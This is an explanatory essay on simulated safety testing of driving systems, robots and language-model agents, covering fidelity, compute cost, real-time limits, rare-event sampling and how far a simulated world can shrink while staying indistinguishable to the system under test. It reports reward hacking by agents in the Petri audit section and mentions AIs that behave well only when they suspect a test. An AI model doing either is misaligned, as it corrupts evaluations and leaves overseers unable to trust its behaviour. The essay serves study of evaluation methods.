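# The cost of faithful simulation in AI safety evaluation, and whether reduced simulations preserve the behaviour that matters

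## What is a simulated safety test, and what does "faithful enough" mean?

A simulated safety test runs an AI system, called the system under test, in an artificial version of the setting where people intend to use it, and checks whether it causes harm there. Carmakers test driving software this way, robotics laboratories test robot-arm controllers, and AI developers test language-model agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a file system. The environment is everything outside the system under test that responds to its actions, and a simulator is a program that stands in for the environment.

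People simulate because real tests are slow, expensive or dangerous. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show, with statistical confidence, that a driving system kills no more often than human drivers do. A software update can then require new evidence. Road tests also expose bystanders to the failures that testers are looking for. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) points out that a computer-using agent acting in a live user account could move real money or do something irreversible on the internet.

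Detailed simulation takes a lot of resources, mostly computing time, so researchers also build reduced simulations, which leave out, merge or coarsen parts of the environment. For example, a driving simulator might drop the camera images and keep only the positions of the cars. But nobody can tell just by looking at a reduced simulation whether its safety results are still correct.

### One test, step by step

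Take a scenario for automated emergency braking that Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues use in *SimFusion* (2026). A car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers fix the starting situation: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and the pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. From there the test runs as a loop:

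1. The simulator turns the current state of the world, $s_t$, into an observation, $o_t$. This could be a camera image, a cloud of laser range points or a plain list of where everything is.
2. The system under test turns the observation into an action, $a_t$, such as pressing the brake. The rule by which it does this is its policy, $\pi$.
3. The simulator works out what the action does to the environment. The car slows a little, the pedestrian takes another step, and the result is a new state, $s_{t+1}$.
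4. The simulator produces an observation of the new state, and the loop goes round again until the car stops, hits someone or runs out of time.

In Yang's notation, the loop is $o_t \sim \mathcal{E}(s_t)$, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t)$, $s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t)$, where "$\sim$" means "drawn at random from", because each step can involve chance. One complete run of the loop is called a rollout.

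After the rollout, a program checks the whole run against a safety property that the testers wrote down beforehand. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aviation example in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. For the car, the property might rule out any collision, or any approach closer than some minimum distance. Testers often also record a continuous score, such as the closest distance between car and pedestrian, to see how near a passing run came to failing and to decide where to look for failures next.

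A test of this form is a closed loop, in which each action changes what the system observes next. Replaying recorded footage can show whether the software spots a pedestrian, but not what happens after the software brakes, because the footage continues as the original driver drove. Some failures occur only in a closed loop. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test-track experiment in which a self-driving car braked for a pedestrian, then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated, and finally hit the pedestrian. The collision resulted from what the car did after it first braked.

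### What the different simulators compute

The simplest driving simulators represent only a map and the position, heading and speed of every road user. *Waymax* (2023) describes one that starts from the first second of a real driving log and then uses models to move the vehicles and pedestrians. The low-compute simulators of Sorokin and colleagues give the driving software the true positions of obstacles, so it never has to find a pedestrian in an image and cannot misread a shadow. They move the car with a "kinematic bicycle model", which treats it as one steered front wheel and one unsteered rear wheel and ignores tyre forces, so the car cannot skid.

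Simulators with a physics engine and rendering include those things. CARLA and BeamNG.tech, the two detailed simulators in the same study, compute forces on the vehicle and draw the scene, so the perception software has to interpret images or laser points. Simulating the motion alone takes more computation. According to *SceneFactory* (2026), a kinematic step is a single trigonometric calculation, while its own physics step solves for a jointed body that can move in ten independent ways.

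Hand-built graphics still look unlike real camera footage, which matters for vision software trained on real footage. One remedy is to reconstruct a scene from recordings of a real drive and move a virtual camera through it. The result can look nearly photographic, but *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that such reconstructions are most reliable close to the recording vehicle's path. This limits their use in safety testing, because a car that swerves to avoid a crash leaves that path.

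Learned video models get around it by generating the images. They are a form of world model, which predicts how an environment responds to actions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a system in which the driving policy sends an action to a conventional program, which updates the state of the scene. The video model receives that state as a sketch of lane lines and boxes, along with its own recent frames and a text description of the weather, and generates the next few camera frames for the policy. Waymo (2026) has built a model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to test its driving software, and the model generates both camera and laser data. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) uses a video model to test robot policies.

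For language-model agents, the environment consists mostly of text, so another language model can write it. Petri, an auditing tool studied in detail in *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), uses three models. An "auditor" invents the situation and writes the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the tools' output. The target, the system under test, responds, and a judge then grades the transcript. If the target asks for the contents of a folder, the auditor makes up a listing, and no real folder needs to exist.

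### Faithful in what respect, and for what?

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real environment in some stated respect, though people talk of "high-fidelity" simulators as if it were one quantity. *OmniDreams* produces photorealistic frames, but it is given the tracks of other road users in advance, for instance from a recorded drive. In that case, the car behind looks real but only repeats what it did in the recording. In research on human drivers in simulators, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) lists visual appearance, motion and sound as separate dimensions of fidelity. It finds no fixed criteria for "low", "medium" and "high", so different studies may classify the same simulator differently.

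Adding detail to one part of a simulation does not necessarily bring the results closer to reality either. *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015) tabulates earlier comparisons, including one in which people drove at about their real-road speed in a simple simulator and more slowly in an advanced one. That is a single study of human drivers, so it is weak evidence. A similar mistake with AI systems is to judge a simulator by how realistic it looks. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, call this the "visual plausibility trap", because a model trained to make convincing pictures can show fire or flowing water that breaks the laws of physics.

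Long before learned simulators arrived, simulation engineers had settled on asking whether a model is valid for a given purpose. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016), in *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*, advise modellers to state the purpose first, then decide how much error that purpose can tolerate, and then build the simplest model that stays within that range. They recommend a separate check for each question the model has to answer. On this view, leaving things out is normal good practice, and "faithful enough" has no meaning until someone has said what the simulation is for.

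The braking car shows how two simplifications can each look harmless when checked separately but together hide a collision. Suppose a simulator models only a dry road and gives the car true positions, which leaves out any delay in perception. If the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and halts 16 metres before the pedestrian. A half-second delay in perception adds 7 metres, and the car still stops 9 metres short. On a wet road, where it slows half as quickly, it stops a little over 2 metres short if perception is prompt. With both the delay and the wet road, it hits the pedestrian at roughly 20 km/h.

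### Ranking, finding and estimating

Testers use simulators mainly to rank systems, find failures and estimate how often failures occur. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that these uses require different kinds of evidence.

Ranking two versions of a controller by safety requires the least accurate simulation, because errors that affect both versions alike don't change which one ranks as safer. Researchers who study human drivers call this relative validity, meaning that effects go in the right direction and have about the right relative size, though the absolute numbers are off. Knapper and colleagues had 16 people drive the same route twice on the road and twice in a simulator while they found their way or talked on the phone. Speeds in the simulator did not match those on the road, but the distractions changed speed in the same direction in both.

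Finding failures requires more of the simulator, which must be able to produce the kind of failure in question. Corso and colleagues write the simulator as a function $f$ that turns a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ (a pedestrian steps out, a sensor reading is wrong) into a course of events. They define falsification as finding one $\mathbf{x}$, however unlikely, for which $f(\mathbf{x})$ violates the safety property $\psi$.

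Estimating a failure rate is the hardest. The failure rate is the probability that a run drawn from the intended conditions of use ends in a defined harm, or in the notation of Corso and colleagues

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

which is the average, over disturbances as they occur in real life, of a quantity that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. The estimate can go wrong in two places. The simulator $f$ may respond incorrectly, or the tester may draw the disturbances in the wrong proportions. A batch of scenarios that someone picked because they tend to cause crashes gives no direct estimate of how often crashes happen.

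An invented example shows how much a simulator's accuracy can differ between ranking controllers and estimating their collision rates. Two braking controllers, A and B, each operate on dry roads in 90% of runs and on wet roads in 10%. The simulator treats every road as dry and is otherwise perfect. The figures are collisions per 10,000 runs.

| | Dry road | Wet road | True failure rate | Rate in the simulator |
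|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Controller B | 3 | 40 | 6.7 | 3 |

(For A, the true rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.) The simulator ranks the controllers correctly but gives each about half its true failure rate. If a regulator allowed 1.5 collisions per 10,000 runs, A would pass in simulation even though its rate on the road is above the limit. More simulated runs would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

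Even the correct ranking is partly luck. If the two wet-road figures were swapped, so that A skidded instead of B, the true rates would be 4.9 for A and 3.7 for B. The simulator would still give 1 for A and 3 for B, and so would wrongly rank A as better. The original ranking was correct only because the controller that did better on dry roads also did better on wet ones, which could not be checked in the simulator.

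Tools are also reused for new purposes. Petri began as a way to explore for bad behaviour, and other researchers have since made it part of a tool that measures how often such behaviour occurs. Slater and colleagues show why that step needs care. They tested for reward hacking, here meaning that an agent uses unintended workarounds to "complete" impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score on a ten-point scale rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read a summary of the benchmark and records of the target's earlier runs on it, even though the target model stayed the same. The change helps someone looking for failures, but someone measuring a rate has to ask which score, if either, is accurate.

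### Missed and spurious failures

A reduced simulation can give the wrong verdict by missing a failure that occurs in reality or in a more detailed simulator, or by producing a spurious failure that occurs in neither. Every skid in the invented example is a missed failure.

Both occur in practice. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes researchers repeating simulated cases on a test track. Of eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation, five were also unsafe on the track and three were not. In another case, the simulated car had kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres, a near miss. The researchers discovered this only because they also track-tested cases that had looked safe in simulation.

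Safety assessors fear missed failures more than spurious ones, mainly because missed failures are harder to discover. When a simulator produces a spurious failure, an engineer has the rollout and can repeat the same starting situation in a better simulator or on a track. If nothing happens there, the engineer has only lost some time. A missed failure looks like any other pass, so nobody has a reason to check it. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result "false confidence". Sorokin and colleagues send doubtful scenarios to the expensive simulator because they regard missed failures as the more critical error. Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2015) make a related distinction for simulation models as a whole. The model builder's risk is that someone rejects a valid model, and the model user's risk is that someone accepts an invalid one. They insist on keeping the user's risk small.

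The usual filters are meant to remove spurious failures. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each failing case in three simulators and counting it as valid only if the system fails in all three. This should remove many failures that are artefacts of a single simulator. However, it still misses failures that all three simulators leave out, and it can discard a real failure that only one of them is detailed enough to show.

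Spurious failures still do harm, because an automated search that follows them uses up its test runs in the wrong region and may never reach the real ones. Missed failures alone are also a poor measure of a simulator, since one in which every run ends in a crash would miss none. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask testers to publish how often each kind of error occurs and to say which kind their method is meant to reduce.

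## What does a detailed simulation cost, and why is real time harder?

The computing bill for a set of simulated tests is roughly a product of three numbers,

$$\text{cost} = c \times L \times n,$$

where $c$ is the computing time behind one simulated second, $L$ is the length of a run in simulated seconds, and $n$ is the number of runs. Suppose a simulator needs ten seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) for each second of driving. A thousand eight-second runs then take about 22 GPU-hours, which most laboratories can afford. Three million of them, which is the sort of number that estimating a small failure rate calls for, take about 67,000.

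A learned simulator also takes compute to train, though its developers only do this once. Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, report that adapting a general video model for driving took about 25,000 GPU-hours for Vista and 50,000 for GEM, two earlier models. Their own method needed 700 GPU-hours for a model with 13 billion parameters. Training can use more compute than running the simulator when each simulated second takes little compute, but it matters much less when each second takes a lot.

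### Why generated video is expensive

Most video world models are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and runs a large neural network over it repeatedly. Each pass, called a denoising step, removes some of the noise, and the finished frames remain after the last step. With 50 steps, generating a few frames takes 50 passes through the whole network.

Detailed simulation can be extremely slow. Rahimi and colleagues give timings for Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA video model, on one A100 GPU at the model's default resolution. The 14-billion-parameter version takes 41 minutes to generate five seconds of video, and the 2-billion-parameter version takes 11 minutes, so $c$ is 492 and 132 GPU-seconds per simulated second, respectively.

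Larger pictures require more computation per pass. The network cuts the compressed video into small patches, and an operation called attention compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. Doubling a picture's height and width gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons. Extra cameras also add patches, as does memory of earlier frames, which the model needs to keep a parked van looking the same from one moment to the next.

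In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) timed several robot-arm simulators on one A100, including BWM at two settings. With one camera at 384 × 512 pixels and 25 frames at a time, BWM produced 4.04 frames per second. At 672 × 896 pixels and 48 frames at a time, it produced 0.75. The larger setting has about three times as many pixels per frame and nearly twice as many frames to keep consistent, and each frame took more than five times as long.

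### Cutting the cost without dropping content

Engineers can make $c$ smaller in several ways while still generating the whole scene. Taking fewer denoising steps has the largest effect. In distillation, they train a "student" model to reach in a few steps roughly what a slower "teacher" reaches in many. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cut the number of steps from about 50 to four or fewer for a single front camera, which raised the speed on one A100 from about 0.5 to 12.4 frames per second. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a seven-camera driving simulator distilled from 40 steps to one.

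The loss in picture quality looks small. Fréchet video distance (FVD), a common measure, compares the statistics of generated and real video, and lower scores are better. It rose from 113.6 to 121.6 in Yan and colleagues' tests. The one-step model in *ZYT-World* stays within 11% of its teacher on FVD and two similar measures.

But these are averages over whole clips, and a safety test may depend on a pedestrian who fills a tiny part of one frame. Rahimi and colleagues also found that FVD agreed poorly with human judgements of driving videos. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports a more relevant check, the scores of a vehicle detector and a lane detector run on the generated frames. When the developers switched to a faster decoder, the component that turns the model's compressed output into pixels, FVD rose from 24.8 to 45.4, but the vehicle-detection score fell only from 0.400 to 0.376 and the lane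 score from 0.828 to 0.813. The detector scores don't show whether a driving system would brake at the same moment.

Engineers can also reduce the number of comparisons the network makes. With four cameras and eight frames each, full attention compares each of the 32 pictures with all 32, which makes 1,024 pairs. If the network instead compares frames over time within each camera (4 × 8² = 256 pairs) and then compares cameras at each moment (8 × 4² = 128), the total is 384. *OmniDreams* and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), whose model generates up to seven camera views, both use a split of this kind.

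Xiaomi's developers measured the gain on one NVIDIA H20 GPU with all seven views, using a model trained at 480p and 540p. The split cut the main network's time for a chunk of two compressed frames from 6.48 to 2.30 seconds. Replacing most of the attention over time with an approximation that needs less compute cut it further to 1.74 seconds, but made picture quality about 2% worse.

The model caches intermediate results for earlier frames so that it doesn't have to process them again when it generates new ones. A cache that kept everything would grow throughout the run, so *OmniDreams* keeps only the results for the first frame and about the last second of video (24 frames for one camera, or 32 for four). A pedestrian hidden behind a van for two seconds no longer appears in those recent frames. The conventional program that tracks the scene still records the pedestrian's position, so the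 model should draw the pedestrian in the right place, but perhaps in different clothes.

Longer runs cost more and also lose quality, because the model builds each new frame on its own slightly faulty earlier ones. In 20-second runs with the best training method NVIDIA's team tried, FVD (a measure of video quality where lower is better) rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A failure late in a long run therefore deserves more suspicion than one near the start.

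Waymo, which announced its own world model in February 2026, also says that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable. Some scenes need them, such as two cars working out who goes first in a narrow lane. Waymo built a leaner variant for these scenes and claims a "dramatic reduction in compute", but it gave no compute figures for either version. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement also contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much compute the leaner variant saves or what it loses.

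Finally, engineers can spread the work over more GPUs. This makes a simulator faster but doesn't make it cheaper, as the figures for *OmniDreams* show. All are for NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, 704 × 1280 pixels per camera and two denoising steps. The last column is $c$, calculated from the measured time per chunk for video that plays at 30 frames per second.

| Cameras | GPUs | Frames per second, per camera | GPU-seconds per simulated second |
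|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 68 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 8 | 103 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 48 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 105 | 4.5 |

One GPU generates a single camera view at more than twice real-time speed. Four views on one GPU take about five and a half times as long to generate as one view, which is well below real-time speed. Giving each camera its own GPU fixes the slowdown with almost no extra computing, because most of the work is done separately for each camera. Going from four GPUs to sixteen roughly doubles the speed but nearly doubles the computing needed for each simulated second.

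Xiaomi's developers divide the work in much the same way. Seven GPUs generate one view each, and an eighth prepares the scene description that guides them. The developers list the model as running in real time.

Simulator speeds are hard to compare because the settings usually differ. Davies and colleagues tested systems as released on one A100, and they acknowledge that the settings were unequal. PrimeSim generated 10.1 moments per second for three cameras at 288 × 384 pixels with four denoising steps. GE-Sim 2.0 generated 2.2 for three cameras, also with four steps, but at 384 × 512 pixels. Ctrl-World generated 0.9 at only 192 × 320 pixels, but with 50 steps. Some of PrimeSim's lead over GE-Sim 2.0 must come from its smaller images.

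### Keeping up with the clock

A simulator runs in real time if it finishes each step within the time that step represents. The speed this requires depends on the application. NVIDIA's team sets the threshold at 30 frames per second, while Yan and colleagues ask for more than 10. PrimeSim works with robot data at 10 steps per second, so it barely runs in real time at 10.1 steps per second. It slows to 7.6 in longer episodes as its cache grows, which is below real time.

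Most simulated tests have no such deadline because they run in lockstep, meaning that the simulator and the system under test take turns and each waits for the other. In CARLA's standard driving benchmark, for example, the simulated world pauses while the driving software computes its next action, then advances by a fixed step, normally 0.05 seconds. A slow simulator makes a lockstep test take longer but doesn't change the result.

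Lockstep also hides the delays of the system under test. If the software takes half a second to notice a pedestrian, the pedestrian politely waits. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, measured how much difference this makes. They kept CARLA in lockstep, which is more stable than letting it run freely, but charged the driving software for its thinking time. When a decision takes $t$ seconds and the simulator moves in steps of $\Delta t$, the car misses

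$$k = \max\left(0, \left\lfloor \frac{t}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor - 1\right)$$

updates, and in the meantime it repeats its last steering and pedal commands. With $t = 0.13$ and $\Delta t = 0.05$, it misses one.

The tests used 220 short routes of about 150 metres each. The driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for violations. The first test gave a driving model called UniAD a series of fixed delays. UniAD scored 32.85 with one decision per second and 39.53 with 20, and the score levelled off above 20. The rise was uneven (five decisions per second scored lower than three), so a difference of a point or two probably means little.

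With each model's actual delays, measured on a server with RTX 4090 GPUs, the VAD model's score fell from 42.35 in ordinary lockstep to 31.92, a loss of about a quarter. TCP, a lighter model, hardly changed and scored 42.63. The two models score about the same in lockstep, but TCP leads by more than ten points when delays are included. Lockstep can therefore distort even a ranking, because it inflates the scores of slow software more than those of fast software.

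UniAD did worse with its own delays than with any of the fixed ones. It averaged 2.3 decisions per second and scored 30.69, less than it had scored with one decision per second. Ji and colleagues traced this to a collision-avoidance routine that takes more than 150 milliseconds and runs only when the software predicts an obstacle in the car's path. The car is therefore slowest to react when it predicts an obstacle, which a test that only added the average delay would miss. The exact numbers would not carry over to a computer inside a car, which has different delays, but the same slowdown could occur there.

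Their method also shows that testers can account for delays without a real-time simulator, as long as they can measure the delays and feed them in. They need real time when part of the loop can't pause, such as a person at a steering wheel, or a physical brake unit or sensor wired to the simulator (called hardware in the loop).

Tests like these need every frame to arrive on time, not just a good average speed. If one frame is late, the person or the hardware reacts to an out-of-date picture, and the simulator has introduced a delay that the real environment doesn't have. The simulator also can't prepare frames far ahead, because they depend on actions that the driver hasn't taken yet. Each real-time rollout has to meet its own deadlines, whereas in lockstep testers can run many rollouts side by side and care only about how long the whole batch takes. A team might therefore pay for sixteen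 GPUs to do in real time what one could do more cheaply overnight.

A real-time simulation must also leave time for the system under test to run. With four cameras, *OmniDreams* generates 16 frames at once, which cover 533 milliseconds. On four GPUs, generating them takes 330 milliseconds, which leaves about 200 for the driving software and for sending data back and forth. On sixteen GPUs, it takes 151 milliseconds, which leaves about 380.

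Generating frames in chunks also delays the driving software's reactions, even in lockstep tests. The simulator needs the car's path for the whole chunk before it can draw the first frame, so the software must commit to a path and cannot react to anything new until the next chunk begins. If a pedestrian steps out just as a 16-frame chunk starts, a car doing 50 km/h travels up to 7.4 metres before it can respond, about as far as with the half-second perception delay in the earlier braking example. This could produce a spurious failure, because the delay comes from the simulator. With one camera, the chunks are half as long and the distance is 3.7 metres. NVIDIA's developers hope eventually to generate one frame at a time.

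### How many runs?

The number of runs depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose that $n$ independent runs all pass. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If none of 3,000 runs fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

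Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for real roads in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

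Simulation makes this safer but can still take a lot of compute. At the same speed, 275 million miles is 11 million hours of driving. Generating just one camera view with *OmniDreams*, at 0.44 GPU-seconds per simulated second, would take nearly 5 million GPU-hours.

Testers therefore usually simulate short encounters, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, instead of long stretches of ordinary driving. To show that a car fails in fewer than one in a million such encounters, they need 3 million runs without a failure. If each run lasts eight seconds, that adds up to about 6,700 hours of simulated time.

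| Simulator | GPU-seconds per simulated second | GPU-hours for 3 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| *OmniDreams*, one camera, one GB300 | 0.44 | 2,950 |
| Any simulator at exactly real-time speed on one GPU | 1 | 6,700 |
| *OmniDreams*, four cameras, one GB300 | 2.4 | 16,100 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 2 billion parameters, one A100 | 132 | 880,000 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 14 billion parameters, one A100 | 492 | 3.3 million |

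With 1,000 GPUs, a simulator running at real-time speed finishes in under seven hours, and the slowest one takes about four and a half months. The rows aren't directly comparable, since a GB300 is much newer and faster than an A100, and nobody would pick the largest Cosmos model for this job. But they show that the choice of simulator can change the cost a thousandfold while the statistics stay the same.

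The bound also holds only for the situations the testers simulated, and only inside the simulator. To convert a failure rate per encounter into a failure rate per mile, they must know how often such encounters happen on the road.

### Simulating the rare cases more often

Nearly all of those 3 million runs are uneventful, so an obvious saving is to simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in life and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the real-life probability of a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$, and $q(\mathbf{x})$ the probability with which the tester draws it. The failure rate is then

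$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim q}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\text{failure}\}\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\right].$$

Each failure counts with a weight, $p/q$, which is small if the tester has made that situation much more common than it really is.

In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out very late in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car hits one in ten of those pedestrians. The car never fails otherwise, so its true failure rate is one in 100,000. A tester who samples encounters as they occur needs 10 million runs to see about 100 failures, which is enough for an estimate accurate to roughly 10%. If the tester instead makes the pedestrian late in half of all runs, 2,000 runs include about 1,000 late pedestrians and about 100 collisions. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in 100,000. This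 estimate is about as accurate as the first and takes a five-thousandth of the runs.

Savings of this size also occur outside invented examples. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated background traffic to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and reported that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two learned sampling methods that found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation found none. That result concerns only finding failures, and estimating how often they occur also requires the weights.

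Calculating the weights requires knowing $p$. If late pedestrians actually turn up in one encounter out of 2,000, the estimate above is five times too low. The sampler must also produce every important kind of failure often enough. Suppose the car has a second fault, such as losing sight of cyclists in low sun, also with a true rate of one in 100,000, and the sampler produces that situation only once in a million runs. The 2,000 runs will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true failure rate. If it does turn up once, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about one in 200, which is 250 times too high.

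*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that under-coverage can make the estimate collapse even when the sampler finds many failures. So a long list of collisions is no evidence that the sampler has found every kind of collision. One advantage of testing language models is that they assign a probability to every text they generate, so testers can calculate $p$, whereas driving testers have to estimate it from traffic data.

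Another method, known as subset simulation, approaches the failures in stages. The tester first estimates how often a car comes within, say, five metres of a pedestrian, then starts from those runs to see how often it comes within three, and so on down to a collision. If each stage has a probability of about one in ten, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event with thousands of runs instead of millions. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, describes this technique. Practitioners told the reviewers that they already use similar methods but struggle when a scenario has many dimensions. The braking scenario has only three numbers to vary, but a busy junction, where every road user can do something different at every moment, has far too many for this method to explore reliably.

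Two recent papers address these weaknesses. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several sampling distributions, which helps when failures fall into separate groups. It accurately estimated probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000, though in numerical examples, not driving tests. Importance sampling is right on average, but after a small number of runs it is hard to know how far off an estimate might be. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed error bound for a limited number of simulations.

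None of this corrects the simulator itself, and importance sampling may rely on a learned simulator where it is weakest. A sampler that targets near-collisions uses most of its runs on events that a simulator trained mainly on ordinary driving footage has had the least chance to learn. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* notes that such footage contains few collisions or emergency manoeuvres. Xiaomi's developers added examples from game engines, video generators and public media, but these make up only about 78,000 of their 12.6 million training clips.

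## Can a smaller world look identical to the system under test?

Fewer denoising steps and better sampling reduce the computation a simulation needs without changing what is in it. Testers can also shrink the simulated world by leaving out anything the system under test could never detect.

The idea is older than AI testing. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a brain kept alive in a vat, with its nerves wired to a computer. When the brain tries to raise a hand, the computer sends it the sight and feeling of a raised hand. Putnam wanted to know what words could mean to such a brain, but his example also shows that the computer doesn't need a real hand to produce this experience, as long as it sends the right signals.

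In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Nick Bostrom (2003) thought that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level was infeasible, but that a simulator would only have to keep the people inside from noticing anything odd. It could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail just before somebody looked through a microscope. Filling in detail at the right moment requires a simulator that can follow what the people inside are thinking. Safety testers can't yet reliably follow a neural network's reasoning, so they need a simulation that stays convincing whatever the system decides to look at.

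### Proving safety against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three parts: a mathematical world model; a safety specification, which states which effects of the AI's actions are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. Such a proof would cover everything the model allows, whereas a batch of test runs covers only those runs. A tester can also use the same model less ambitiously, by running the system in it and observing what it does.

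A proof about a model is only as reliable as the model, and the main objection to Dalrymple's plan is that nobody can build one precise enough. A commenter on an earlier outline of the plan guessed that the simulation would take closer to sixty years than six. Another replied that Dalrymple had in mind a very coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation. A third thought the plan demanded more rigour than was feasible, and suggested testing the AI in a variety of less precise models so that the verdict wouldn't depend on any single one. He thought this might give 80% confidence, instead of the 95% or more that Dalrymple seemed to want.

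These numbers are guesses, but the exchange shows where the participants disagree. They all expect the model to leave out a great deal, and they differ over how much it can omit before a guarantee becomes worthless. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) answers the narrower question of how much testers can leave out if the system under test must never be able to tell the difference.

### What the system under test can observe

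Rosas and colleagues start from the interface, which consists of the probability of every sequence of observations, given every sequence of actions:

$$\mathcal{I} = \left\{ \Pr(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \;:\; n = 1, 2, 3, \dots \right\}.$$

The only restriction is that later actions can't change the probabilities of earlier observations.

The interface doesn't include the system's policy, $\pi$. The probability of a complete run is the product of the two:

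$$\Pr(a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n, o_n) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid \text{run so far})\right] \times \Pr(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

The first factor depends only on the system under test and the second only on the simulator. So if two simulators have the same interface, any system will produce the same runs with the same probabilities in both. This holds for a thermostat, for an AI much cleverer than its testers, and for an AI that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Such an AI can't tell the small simulator from the large one, though it might tell both from reality if the large one is unrealistic.

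Nobody could run a simulation from the interface alone. With just two possible actions and two possible observations, a table for runs of 20 steps has about a trillion entries. A practical simulator needs a memory, which Rosas and colleagues represent with a transducer. This is a machine with a hidden state $s$ that takes in an action, puts out an observation and moves to a new state. Its kernel, $\kappa(s', o \mid s, a)$, is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ produces observation $o$ and leads to state $s'$. Starting from a state drawn with probability $p(s_0)$, the transducer generates the interface

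$$\Pr(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_n} p(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{n} \kappa(s_t, o_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t),$$

which adds up every path that the hidden state could have taken.

Every interface has at least one transducer, because the state can be a complete record of the run. Rosas and colleagues compare this transducer to Funes, the Borges character who can't forget anything. The record grows without limit, so the practical question is which distinctions a simulator can safely discard.

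### Merging states

Some states differ in ways that never affect an observation. A tester can put two states, $s$ and $r$, in the same group if they meet two conditions:

1. Every action produces each observation with the same probability from both states.
2. After every action and observation, both states move into each group with the same probability.

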